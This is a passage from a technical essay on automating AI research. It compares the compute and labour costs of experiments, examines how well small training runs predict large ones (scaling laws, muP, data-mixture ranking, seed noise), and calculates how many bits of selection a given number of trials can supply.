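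Compute starts to cost more than the agent's work at about two GPU-hours. Moshi's runs of less than one GPU-month averaged about 100 GPU-hours, which would cost $200 at the same price, at least 50 times as much as the agent's work. Human labour is more expensive than an agent. In an invented example, a researcher who costs $100 an hour and spends two hours on each experiment also adds $200. For an experiment of that size, replacing the researcher with an agent would nearly halve the total cost, and almost all of the rest would be compute.

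Agents therefore help most with very small experiments, which people could not set up fast enough to keep the chips busy, and much less with larger ones. Excluding its ordinary language model, Moshi used about 320 GPU-years, enough for 34 million five-minute runs on one GPU or 64 runs of five GPU-years each. An agent could help with the millions of small runs, but could not fit more of the large ones into the same compute.

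Compute probably now limits experiments at frontier companies more than staff does, at least for trials large enough to influence a final run. Hugging Face says that two or three people with enough computing could pre-train a model like Llama 3 today, which suggests that staff are not the main shortage. Epoch AI also cited the cost of large experiments in explaining GPT-5's size. Morrison and colleagues expect automated research to increase the share of compute that goes to experiments. Staff are still needed to decide what to test, and Hugging Face warns that well-run tests of unimportant choices waste as much compute as careless tests of important ones.

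### How many trials succeed

The table compares the number of trials with the number of changes that people or agents adopted. For LISA, the number adopted is an upper limit, calculated as if every grid search produced one useful choice.

| Search | What varied | Trials | Adopted | Share adopted | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, up to 7 billion weights | Design, settings and data | 3,534 runs | Not recorded | Unknown | Not recorded |
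| LISA | Settings | 4,789 jobs in 123 searches | At most 123 | At most 2.6% | Not reported |
| Architecture search by So and colleagues | Network design | Equivalent to 3,260 full runs | 1 design | Unknown, as the number of designs is not given | 0.1 BLEU points |
| OLMo 2 merging test, 7 billion weights | Data mixture and order | 18 runs | 1 practice | Not meaningful | Merged model equal or better on all 6 mixtures |
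| Autoresearch, 12 layers | Training code | About 700 | About 20 | 2.9% | 11% less training time on a 24-layer model |
| Autoresearch, eight GPUs | Training code | 276 | 29 | 10.5% | Not reported |
| Simple loop tested by Hogan and colleagues, under 100 million weights | Design and settings | 50 | 3 | 6% | Final score 1.020, against 1.248 for a single attempt |
| AlphaLab with GPT-5.2, under 100 million weights | Design and settings | 50 | Not recorded | Unknown | 22% better than a single attempt |

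The only success rates that count individual changes are therefore 2.9%, 6% and 10.5%, all from agents. Human researchers might do better because they reject weak ideas before testing them, or worse because a large model's recipe has fewer easy improvements left. Moshi's log could have shown the human success rate for one project if it had included the team's decisions as well as its runs.

Some of the changes that agents keep may also be lucky. Suppose that none of the changes has any effect and that each score differs from the others only by chance. The loop compares every new score with the best so far. When it has $k$ scores, counting the starting baseline, the latest is the best of them with probability $1/k$. After $n$ trials the expected number of apparent improvements is

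$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Chance alone would produce about 3.5 kept changes in 50 trials, 5.2 in 276 and 6.1 in 700. The simple loop kept three out of 50, so the count is no evidence that it found anything. The size of its gain is better evidence, because 1.020 is far below the 1.248 of a single attempt, and repeated campaigns differed by much less than that gap. Karpathy's 20 and 29 kept changes are well above what chance would produce. The 20 also made a larger model train faster, although he had not used that model to select them. This supports the set as a whole, but a few of the 20 may still do nothing.

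## How well do small runs predict the large one?

Under good conditions, small runs predict the loss of a much larger run of the same recipe to within about 1%. They are less reliable for choosing between recipes. In published tests with large models of around a billion weights, small runs put two data mixtures in the right order roughly 75% to 90% of the time. Most of the runs behind a model are small, so their contribution to the search depends mainly on how well they rank candidates.

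### A ladder of sizes

Teams test at small scale because the compute needed for training rises steeply with model size. A bigger model needs more computation for each token and more tokens to train well. If both grow in proportion to the model's size, total compute grows with the square of that size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run at 1 billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

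Teams therefore often test many candidates at the smallest size, retest the best at a larger size and repeat. In this invented example, the team keeps the best quarter at each step and gives each remaining candidate four times the compute.

| Step | Candidates | Compute per run | Compute for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 256 |

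The ladder takes 340 runs and 1,024 units of compute. Running all 256 candidates at 64 units would take 16,384 units, or 16 times as much. If the winner then gets a final run of 256 units, that run makes up 20% of the total. This is within the range estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, although their budgets also cover much that isn't search.

Real ladders differ in what they increase. *Muon* (2025) describes a sweep that increases model size from 17.5 million to 202.7 million weights. Each step doubles the network's width, which roughly quadruples the compute per run, and halves the number of values tried for each of two settings, which leaves a quarter of the combinations. *Faynt* (2026), about programs that play the video game *Melee*, describes a ladder that increases training length. The team started training 16 versions of a 75-million-weight model, then repeatedly dropped the half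 with the higher loss and continued training the rest. This took about 39% of the compute needed to train all 16 to the end.

Franceschi and colleagues point out that this kind of search, called successive halving, works only if rankings at one step closely match those at the next. But it can tolerate some disagreement. Suppose 256 candidates' scores in the smallest runs and at full size are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75. The candidate that would be best at full size then has about a 98% chance of ranking in the top quarter in the smallest runs. That chance falls to about 70% with a correlation of 0.4, and to 25% with no correlation. These figures assume that the disagreements are random. A change that helps only large models would fail in the smallest runs every time.

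### Predicting the loss

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its compute. For compute $C$, a common form is

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c .$$

The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used, because part of any text is unpredictable. The team trains several small models with the same recipe, finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that fit their losses, and uses those values to predict the loss at the compute planned for the final run.

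The best-known example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using the run's partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, has since made a forecast that is easier to check. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that the team registered in advance a forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion weights. The forecast came within 0.2% of the model's final loss and used 1/300 of the compute of the full run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team later forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts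 model with 129 billion weights, and that the run reached a lower loss.

Tests on old data give larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits two formulas to 221 runs of up to 4 billion weights, and these predict 24 larger runs with average errors of 1.3% and 0.8%. In a separate test, a formula without a floor on the loss predicted a loss 0.5 too low for a model of 12 billion weights.

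These errors in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that nearly all studies that fit a formula without a floor on the loss find that loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes about $1.01^{20} \approx 1.22$ times as much compute. By this rough conversion, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to 4% of compute and an error of 1.3% to about 30%. A team could detect many modest improvements to a recipe with the smaller error, but could miss most of them with the larger one.

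Prediction errors also grow with the distance between the small runs and the target. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the error from uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of that distance. If the estimate of the exponent $b$ is off by 0.01, the predicted gap above the floor is off by about 7% at a thousand times the compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a formula at 14 and 30 million weights and predicts losses up to 600 million weights with a typical error of about 8%. That may be accurate enough to plan how much data to collect, but it is much too coarse for choosing between similar recipes.

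The floor is the hardest part to estimate. Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million weights. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

This uncertainty affected a choice between putting the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, before or after each block. Lourie and colleagues made 1,535 small runs, which together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion weights. Putting the layers before each block worked better at the sizes they tested. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that putting the layers after each block would eventually work better, but when the designs shared a floor, the curves predicted that putting them before would stay ahead. Lourie and colleagues didn't rely on the extrapolation,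 and preferred putting the layers before each block because that design was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested.

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that for models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ operations, scores stay near chance while the probability the models assign to the right answer rises steadily. Marin therefore forecasts the probability first and converts it into a score.

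### Carrying settings up with muP

A learning rate that suits a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. With optimizers like AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the network's width. A neuron in a layer $m$ times as wide adds up $m$ times as many of these changes, so its output moves $m$ times as far if they mostly push in the same direction.

*Maximal update parametrization*, or muP, compensates for this. In the version that *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes, the weight matrices inside a network $m$ times as wide use

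$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{\eta}{m}, \qquad \text{initial spread of weights} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the small model's values. The initial weights need the smaller correction because they are random and partly cancel when added. The rules also divide the input to the output layer by $m$. A team can then tune the small model and use the same $\eta$ for the large one.

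*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tests this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The team chose the settings by random search on a model with 40 million weights, about 170 times smaller, and the search used 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model. The large model trained with these settings beat the original 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and was comparable to the 13-billion-weight version. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.0% with no examples in the prompt, against 67.4% for the original and 70.9% for the 13-billion-weight model. To rule out differences in the code, the team also retrained the 6.7-billion-weight model with the original settings, and it scored 66.7%.

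Models can differ in training length as well as width, and later work has found that muP alone does not correct for length. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings for short runs need adjusting for longer ones. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that lower peak learning rates work better for longer runs, and adds a correction based on the cube root of the run's length. Marin uses a similar correction, with a power of 0.3. This cuts the learning rate to about a fifth between its reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and the largest Delphi model's run of 628 billion, before any correction for model size.

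The theory behind muP may also explain only part of its success. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory's assumptions held only briefly at the start of practical training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept the updates in proportion across model widths. Settings can therefore transfer badly if a team applies the muP rules but handles weight decay differently.

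A setting may also fail when the task and depth change together. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* describes tuning an image model on a small dataset, then using the same settings to train a deeper model on the much larger ImageNet. The muP version fit the training data less well than the alternatives, apparently because its updates were too large for the deeper layers. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison is not neutral.

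Imperfect transfer matters less in large models because they are less sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss in a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. The smallest models in a series of model sizes therefore need the most tuning. Trying only 4 or 16 settings at each size did not produce a usable scaling law, and the fit became accurate only with 256. A team that tests a new design once with default settings may reject it because those settings suit the old design.

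### When the order changes

Some failures disrupt large training runs but not small ones that use the same settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) examines two such failures, in which numbers inside the network grow out of control, one in attention and one in the output layer. Raising the learning rate reproduced both in small models, so a small test can reveal the problem if someone knows to look for it.

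Marin ran into this difficulty when it trained a model with 32 billion weights using a recipe it had already used for a smaller one. Training went roughly as planned for about 70,000 steps, but the loss spiked much more often than before. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the spikes later stopped and the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. The team also had to repeat the last phase of training after finding contaminated data and a fault in how it shuffled the data.

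*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers at four model sizes. The best alternatives to AdamW adjust whole matrices of weights together. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much compute as they did at 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in a run as the learning rate fell, so researchers who stopped trials early could pick the wrong one. However, *Logarithmic-time Schedules* cites work that found a steady gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times when researchers transferred settings with muP. Some of the decline may therefore come from tuning rather than size.

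*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a clearer reversal. A group of optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient beat AdamW in small models with large batches, but lost that advantage in a larger model.

These reversals matter most when they are systematic. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tests known improvements in a small model and finds that the ones that depend on large amounts of compute had no effect or made the model slightly worse. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which building assumptions about language into a design can help a small model that lacks the capacity to learn the full structure, but hold back a larger model that could learn it. A ladder would tend to drop the first kind of change too early and promote the second.

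### Choosing data

Researchers have measured the accuracy of small-run rankings most carefully for training data. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 collections of text and finds that results from models of 150 million weights correctly predict which of two collections is better for a model of 1 billion weights in about 80% of cases. None of the eight methods based on scaling laws did better than simply comparing models of a single size, given the same compute.

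Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 data recipes using more than 20,000 runs. They tuned the large model separately for each recipe, as a company would, and found that small models with the usual fixed learning rate ranked the recipes poorly. In one case, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset, one deduplicated more strictly than the other.

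They explain this by looking at one training step. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_v$ the gradient on the test data, and $H$ the matrix that describes the curvature of the test loss, the change in test loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_v \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g .$$

At a tiny learning rate the first term dominates, and it measures how closely the training data matches the test data. At an ordinary rate, the second term can outweigh a difference in the first. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which ranks the data better even though the models learn less.

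The table compares these results with *Olmix*'s tests of its small proxy runs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Figures marked with an asterisk are converted between rank correlation and the share of pairs in the right order, so that the results are comparable. The conversion assumes that scores follow normal distributions.

| Test | Proxy size (weights) | Target size (weights) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
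|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmix* | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 | 77%* |
| *Olmix* | 30 million | 1 billion | 0.90 | 86%* |
| *DataDecide* | 150 million | 1 billion | 0.8* | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70 to 125 million | about 0.8 billion | under 0.75 | under 78%* |
| Wang and colleagues, lower learning rate | 70 to 125 million | about 0.8 billion | over 0.92 | over 88%* |

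How well small runs predict the large one also depends on what the team wants the model to be good at. *Domain2Vec* (2025) finds that the ranking of data mixtures barely changes between 83 million and 1.6 billion weights if the test text stays the same, but varies a lot from one test text to another. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that rankings from models of 70 million weights are good for one kind of web text but much less so when the mixture has to do well on several averages at once. Frontier companies face the harder case because they want a model that is good at many things.

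### Post-training depends on the base

A post-training trial can give a different answer on a different base model, even one of the same size. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards still raised the mathematics scores of Qwen base models, while Llama models eventually got worse. Much of the apparent gain in one Qwen model came from adapting to the format of the questions. A team that tested only on Qwen could have mistakenly credited the improvement to its reward design.

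The difference can appear within a single training run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two saved versions of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, and its results varied more.

One reason is that a model can practise only answers it sometimes produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the probability the base model gives to an answer strongly affects how easily reinforcement learning can teach it. Teams can still tune settings on a smaller model from the same family as the target, with the same architecture, as *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. But the results may not hold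 for the next base model, which helps explain why the Olmo 3 team had to repeat post-training for each one.

### Differences between identical runs

Two runs with the same recipe don't give exactly the same model if their *random seeds* differ, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

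The noise can still be larger than the effect of a change. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial symbol sequences helps a model of 3 billion weights. Across three random seeds, the change in score on a grammar benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while scores on HellaSwag and on a test of predicting a passage's last word improved with every seed.

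Averaging over tasks reduces the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last tenth of a run three times with different data. Average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, although one benchmark varied by 1.7 points. The three runs shared their first 90%, so this probably understates the variation between completely separate runs.

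Fine-tuning can be noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures how much results vary between training runs with different seeds, on a benchmark of about 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

If one recipe is better on average by one standard deviation of the variation between seeds, a single run of each puts them in the right order about 76% of the time. Comparing the averages of four runs of each raises that to 92% but takes four times the compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that, because of this variation, training several small models is sometimes more useful for a forecast than training one large one.

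### How much a trial counts

Noise and differences between sizes both weaken the link between a trial and the final run. Let $r$ be the correlation between candidates' true scores at small and full size, $\sigma_c$ the spread of those true scores at small size, and $\sigma_n$ the spread due to seeds. The correlation that a team actually gets from single small runs is

$$r_{\text{trial}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2}} .$$

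If $r$ is 0.9 and the two spreads are equal, the trial's correlation with the true full-size score is 0.64. Running four seeds per candidate raises it to 0.80. When the candidates are nearly equal in quality, which is likely late in a project, $\sigma_c$ shrinks and the correlation falls even if the small model is an excellent proxy.

A trial helps with the final choice only to the extent that its result correlates with the result at full scale. In the invented ladder, three quarters of the 340 runs are at the smallest size, where that correlation is probably weakest, so counting every run equally would overstate the search. A run whose result is unrelated to full-scale performance adds no bits of selection, even if the team acts on it.

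The correlation at frontier scale is unknown. The data-ranking tests above used target models of at most 1.6 billion weights, and Marin's forecasts cover much larger models but follow one recipe as it scales up instead of comparing several. A company could measure the correlation only by training competing recipes at or near full size, the expense that small runs are meant to avoid.

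## How many bits can a given number of trials supply?

A thousand trials that perfectly predict full-scale results can supply anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bits of selection, depending mostly on how many separate decisions people make with them. Noise lowers these figures, sometimes by more than 90%.

### One pool of candidates

Picking one of $N$ candidates supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so each doubling of the pool adds only one bit.

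The figure is a maximum because people rarely begin by thinking that all the candidates are equally likely to win. If candidate $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of winning, the choice supplies on average

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

bits, a quantity called the *entropy* of the choice. Suppose a team gives one favourite an even chance of being the best of 1,000 and divides the other half equally among the remaining 999. Running the trials and picking the winner then supplies about 6 bits on average, because the team already had a good idea of the answer.

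The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much better the winner is. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one rises very slowly as the pool grows. The table includes a pool of 27, the size of Meta's pool on Chatbot Arena.

| Candidates | Most bits | Expected quality of the best (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
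| 27 | 4.75 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 11.0 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

The second thousand trials use as many resources as the first but raise the expected best result by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the candidates are minor variations on one recipe, the standard deviation is small, and even the best of a million may be hardly better than the average.

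### Many rounds

Now suppose the laboratory tests ten candidates, keeps the best, builds ten new candidates on it, and continues this way for 100 rounds. It has still made 1,000 trials, but each round supplies up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, for a total of up to 332. The total is higher because ten possible outcomes in each round make $10^{100}$ possible histories, each of which can end in a different recipe, while the single pool has only 1,000 possible outcomes.

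The total is higher still if the laboratory tests one change at a time against an *incumbent*, the best recipe so far, whose score it already knows. Each trial then supplies up to one bit, because it ends in a decision to accept or reject the change.

| How the laboratory uses 1,000 trials | Decisions | Options per decision | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Rounds of 100 | 10 | 100 | 66 |
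| Rounds of 10 | 100 | 10 | 332 |
| Pairs | 500 | 2 | 500 |
| Single changes against a known incumbent | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

The last row assumes a thousand separate changes. Ten accept-or-reject tests of ten new learning rates determine only one setting. The result is one of eleven options, the ten new rates or the old one, so the tests supply at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. Counting one bit per test would overstate the selection almost threefold.

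Testing in rounds also brings larger gains, though the gains grow less than the number of bits. In an invented example, a recipe consists of 100 separate choices with ten options each, and the options' effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and add up. If a laboratory tests 1,000 complete recipes assembled at random, their total effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the best lies about 32 units above the average. If it instead uses the 1,000 trials to settle the choices one after another, with ten trials each, it gains about 1.54 units per choice, or 154 in all. The rounds supply 33 times as many bits and almost five times the gain.

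Rounds take time, however, because each has to wait for the one before. A thousand five-minute runs, one after another, take three and a half days, so an agent working in a loop on a tiny model can make hundreds of successive decisions. A thousand week-long runs would take 19 years. Laboratories can shorten this by having several teams work on separate parts of the recipe at once, but then somebody has to check that the parts work together. Large trials therefore tend to come in few rounds, and they supply few bits for the computing they use.

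### The record sets the ceiling

A team may also use trials in ways that fit none of these patterns, such as fitting a curve to all its results, changing its plans after a surprising failure, or stopping a series early. A more general limit covers all of these uses, because a team can only use the information it gets from the trials.

Let $K$ stand for everything the team knew apart from its trials, including papers from elsewhere and any coin tosses it uses to break ties. Let $T$ be the record of trial results and $R$ the chosen recipe. The team chooses from what it knows and what it has seen, so $R$ is a function of $K$ and $T$. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average number of bits needed to specify $X$ to someone who already knows $Y$. The information that the results put into the choice is then

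$$I(R;T \mid K) = H(R \mid K) - H(R \mid K,T) = H(R \mid K) \le H(T \mid K).$$

Anyone who knows both $K$ and the record $T$ can work out the recipe, so $H(R \mid K,T)$ is zero. For the same reason, specifying the recipe to someone who knows $K$ can't take more bits than specifying the record, which gives the inequality. Trials therefore cannot add more information than their record contains.

It doesn't matter that researchers choose each experiment after seeing the results of earlier ones. If $T_i$ is the result of trial $i$, the information in the whole record is a sum,

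$$H(T \mid K) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(T_i \mid T_1,\dots,T_{i-1},K),$$

and each term is at most one bit if the result is simply a pass or a fail. So 1,000 passes and fails can never supply more than 1,000 bits, whatever the team does with them.

Recording more about each trial raises the number of bits it can supply. A loss written to four digits can take 10,000 values, so it can supply up to 13.3 bits per trial. A full ranking of 1,000 candidates contains about 8,500 bits, compared with 10 for identifying the best one. A team that fits a formula to hundreds of losses, as Liew and Kato did, can use more of this information than one that keeps only the best run. But the later digits of a loss are mostly noise, and few decisions depend on the order of the 600th and 601st candidates.

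The ceiling falls when the results are predictable. If an idea works with probability $p$, an accept-or-reject result carries on average

$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. For one idea in 20 this is 0.29 bits. An acceptance supplies 4.3 bits because it was unlikely, while a rejection supplies only 0.07. A thousand such tests supply at most 286 bits, and about three quarters of them come from the 50 or so acceptances.

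The same formula applies to the AI agents that tuned nanochat. Karpathy's run, which kept 20 changes from 700 experiments, supplied at most 131 bits. The tally of 29 changes kept out of 276 gives at most 134 bits, although the 700-experiment run made two and a half times as many trials. Both searches probably supplied less information about which changes actually help, because the formula counts changes kept by luck along with real improvements.

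### What repeated testing reveals about a test set

Other machine learning researchers have used the same reasoning to work out how often people can safely reuse a test set. Each time people revise a model after seeing its score, they use a little information about the particular questions in the test. After enough rounds, the model may do well on those questions but no better on new ones.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem for competitions like those on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions and a public leaderboard ranks them. The method compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a margin $\eta$, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows the old best score. Contestants therefore don't see small improvements that could be luck.

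The displayed score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of when it changed and to what value describes everything a contestant has seen. Blum and Hardt show that after $t$ submissions this list fits into

$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}$$

bits. A contestant whose submissions depend only on the displayed scores can therefore reach at most $2^B$ different models.

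With a margin of 0.01, $B$ is about 1,900 bits after 1,000 submissions and only about 2,900 after a million. A leaderboard that showed every score to the nearest hundredth could reveal up to 6,700 bits after 1,000 submissions and 6.7 million after a million. In their analysis, the error of the ordinary Kaggle leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, $k$, while the Ladder's grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples.

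The number of bits matters because it limits how far a score can mislead. For any one model chosen in advance, the score on a large test set is very unlikely to be far from the true value. With $2^B$ possible models, the chance that at least one of them has a score wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2 \cdot 2^{B}\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For a test of 10,000 questions, setting this chance to 5% gives a worst-case bound on the error of 2.3 percentage points for a choice worth 10 bits and 10.8 points for one worth 332 bits. Running many rounds lets trials put more information into a recipe, but it also gives the recipe more opportunity to fit the test.

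Ordinary competitors seem to overfit much less than the worst case allows. When Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack, the Kaggle method's accuracy fell rapidly, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the differences between the two methods' leaderboards were not statistically significant.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a broader version of the argument. It introduces *max-information*, a measure of how much an analyst has learned about a dataset, and proves that a low value guarantees that results will hold on new data. One way to keep it low is to report results briefly, since a short description cannot reveal much. Another is differential privacy, which computes results so that no single person's data has much effect on them. Brief reporting does not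 ensure differential privacy, since even a one-word answer can reveal something about an individual, but the limits on max-information still apply to a long series of analyses that uses both methods.

### Noisy trials

So far the scores have been exact. Small runs predict large ones imperfectly, so let $r$ be the correlation between a candidate's trial score and its true quality at full scale. If both follow a joint normal distribution, seeing the score reduces the variance of the team's estimate of the quality from $\sigma^2$ to $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$. The entropy of a normal distribution is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, so the information in one result is the difference,

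$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2).$$

This is 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.2 bits for a correlation of 0.5. It grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1, because an exact number can have any number of digits.

Noise also reduces the expected gain from picking the top scorer. Because some of a high score is luck, the best guess of a candidate's true quality is $r$ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The expected gain is therefore multiplied by $r$. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has a true quality only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, about the same as the best of 12 candidates scored without noise. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about as good as the best of 340.

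The table's last column shows how much information the decisions on 1,000 changes contain about which changes truly help. The calculation assumes that each change is as likely to help as to hurt, and that the team keeps every change that scores better than the incumbent. Each decision is then correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Correlation | Bits in one result | True quality of the top scorer among 1,000 (standard deviations above the mean) | Bits from 1,000 accept-or-reject tests |
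|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.9 | 406 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 27 |

Accepting or rejecting a change uses less information than the score contains, because it ignores the size of the difference. At a correlation of 0.9, each decision keeps about 0.4 bits of the 1.2 available. A team recovers some of the rest if it treats narrow and clear wins differently, for example by retesting the narrow ones.

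Repeating a test is an inefficient way to get more bits. In the earlier case, seed noise is as large as the real spread between candidates, and small models would predict large ones with a correlation of 0.9 if there were no seed noise. One run then supplies 0.37 bits. Averaging four runs of the same candidate supplies 0.75 bits, while running four different candidates once each supplies 1.5 bits in total. This favours testing many ideas once over testing a few ideas carefully, at least early on. Before a final run that costs tens of millions of dollars, a team may reasonably repeat tests to be more certain about one decision.

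### Information and optimization power

The number of bits that trials put into a recipe is easy to confuse with another quantity that people also measure in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* that one could measure how strongly a process steers towards what it favours. The method ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, takes the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome achieved, and calculates

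$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2(\text{that fraction}).$$

An outcome in the top thousandth scores 10 bits, and one in the top millionth scores 20.

When a single pool is scored exactly, the two measures agree. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, and because that candidate is in the top thousandth of the pool, its optimization power is also about 10 bits. Noisy scores lower the optimization power. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the top scorer's average quality is a level that about 5% of candidates reach, so its optimization power is a little over 4 bits.

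Optimization power can also exceed the number of selection bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single bit of observation can make an arbitrarily large amount of optimization possible. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has worked out from theory two complete recipes, each excellent for one kind of chip and useless for the other, but doesn't know which kind it will receive. One trial shows which recipe to use. The result supplies one selection bit, but the chosen recipe may be better than all but one in a million possible recipes, which is 20 bits of optimization power.

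Most of the power in that case comes from the engineers' theory, which the ceiling on trials includes in $K$. The measured power also depends on which outcomes are ranked. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several proposals, uses a default distribution for this purpose, meaning the outcomes one would expect if nobody acted or if people took some default action. A new recipe might be in the top tenth of a laboratory's shortlist but extraordinarily rare among all possible computer programs, because almost none of them trains a language model. A figure for the optimization power behind a frontier model therefore means little without its default, and no number of trials can set a lower or upper limit on it.

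### Bits per generation in evolution

Geneticists counted bits of selection long before anyone applied the idea to AI research. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He found that it accumulates in proportion to the *substitutional load*, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an old one.

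A short calculation shows where the proportion comes from. In a large population, a gene version with frequency $p$ and advantage $s$ spreads at the rate $s\,p(1-p)$. Until it has replaced the old version, the population's average fitness is $s(1-p)$ below the best. Adding up this shortfall from the starting frequency $p_0$ gives

$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

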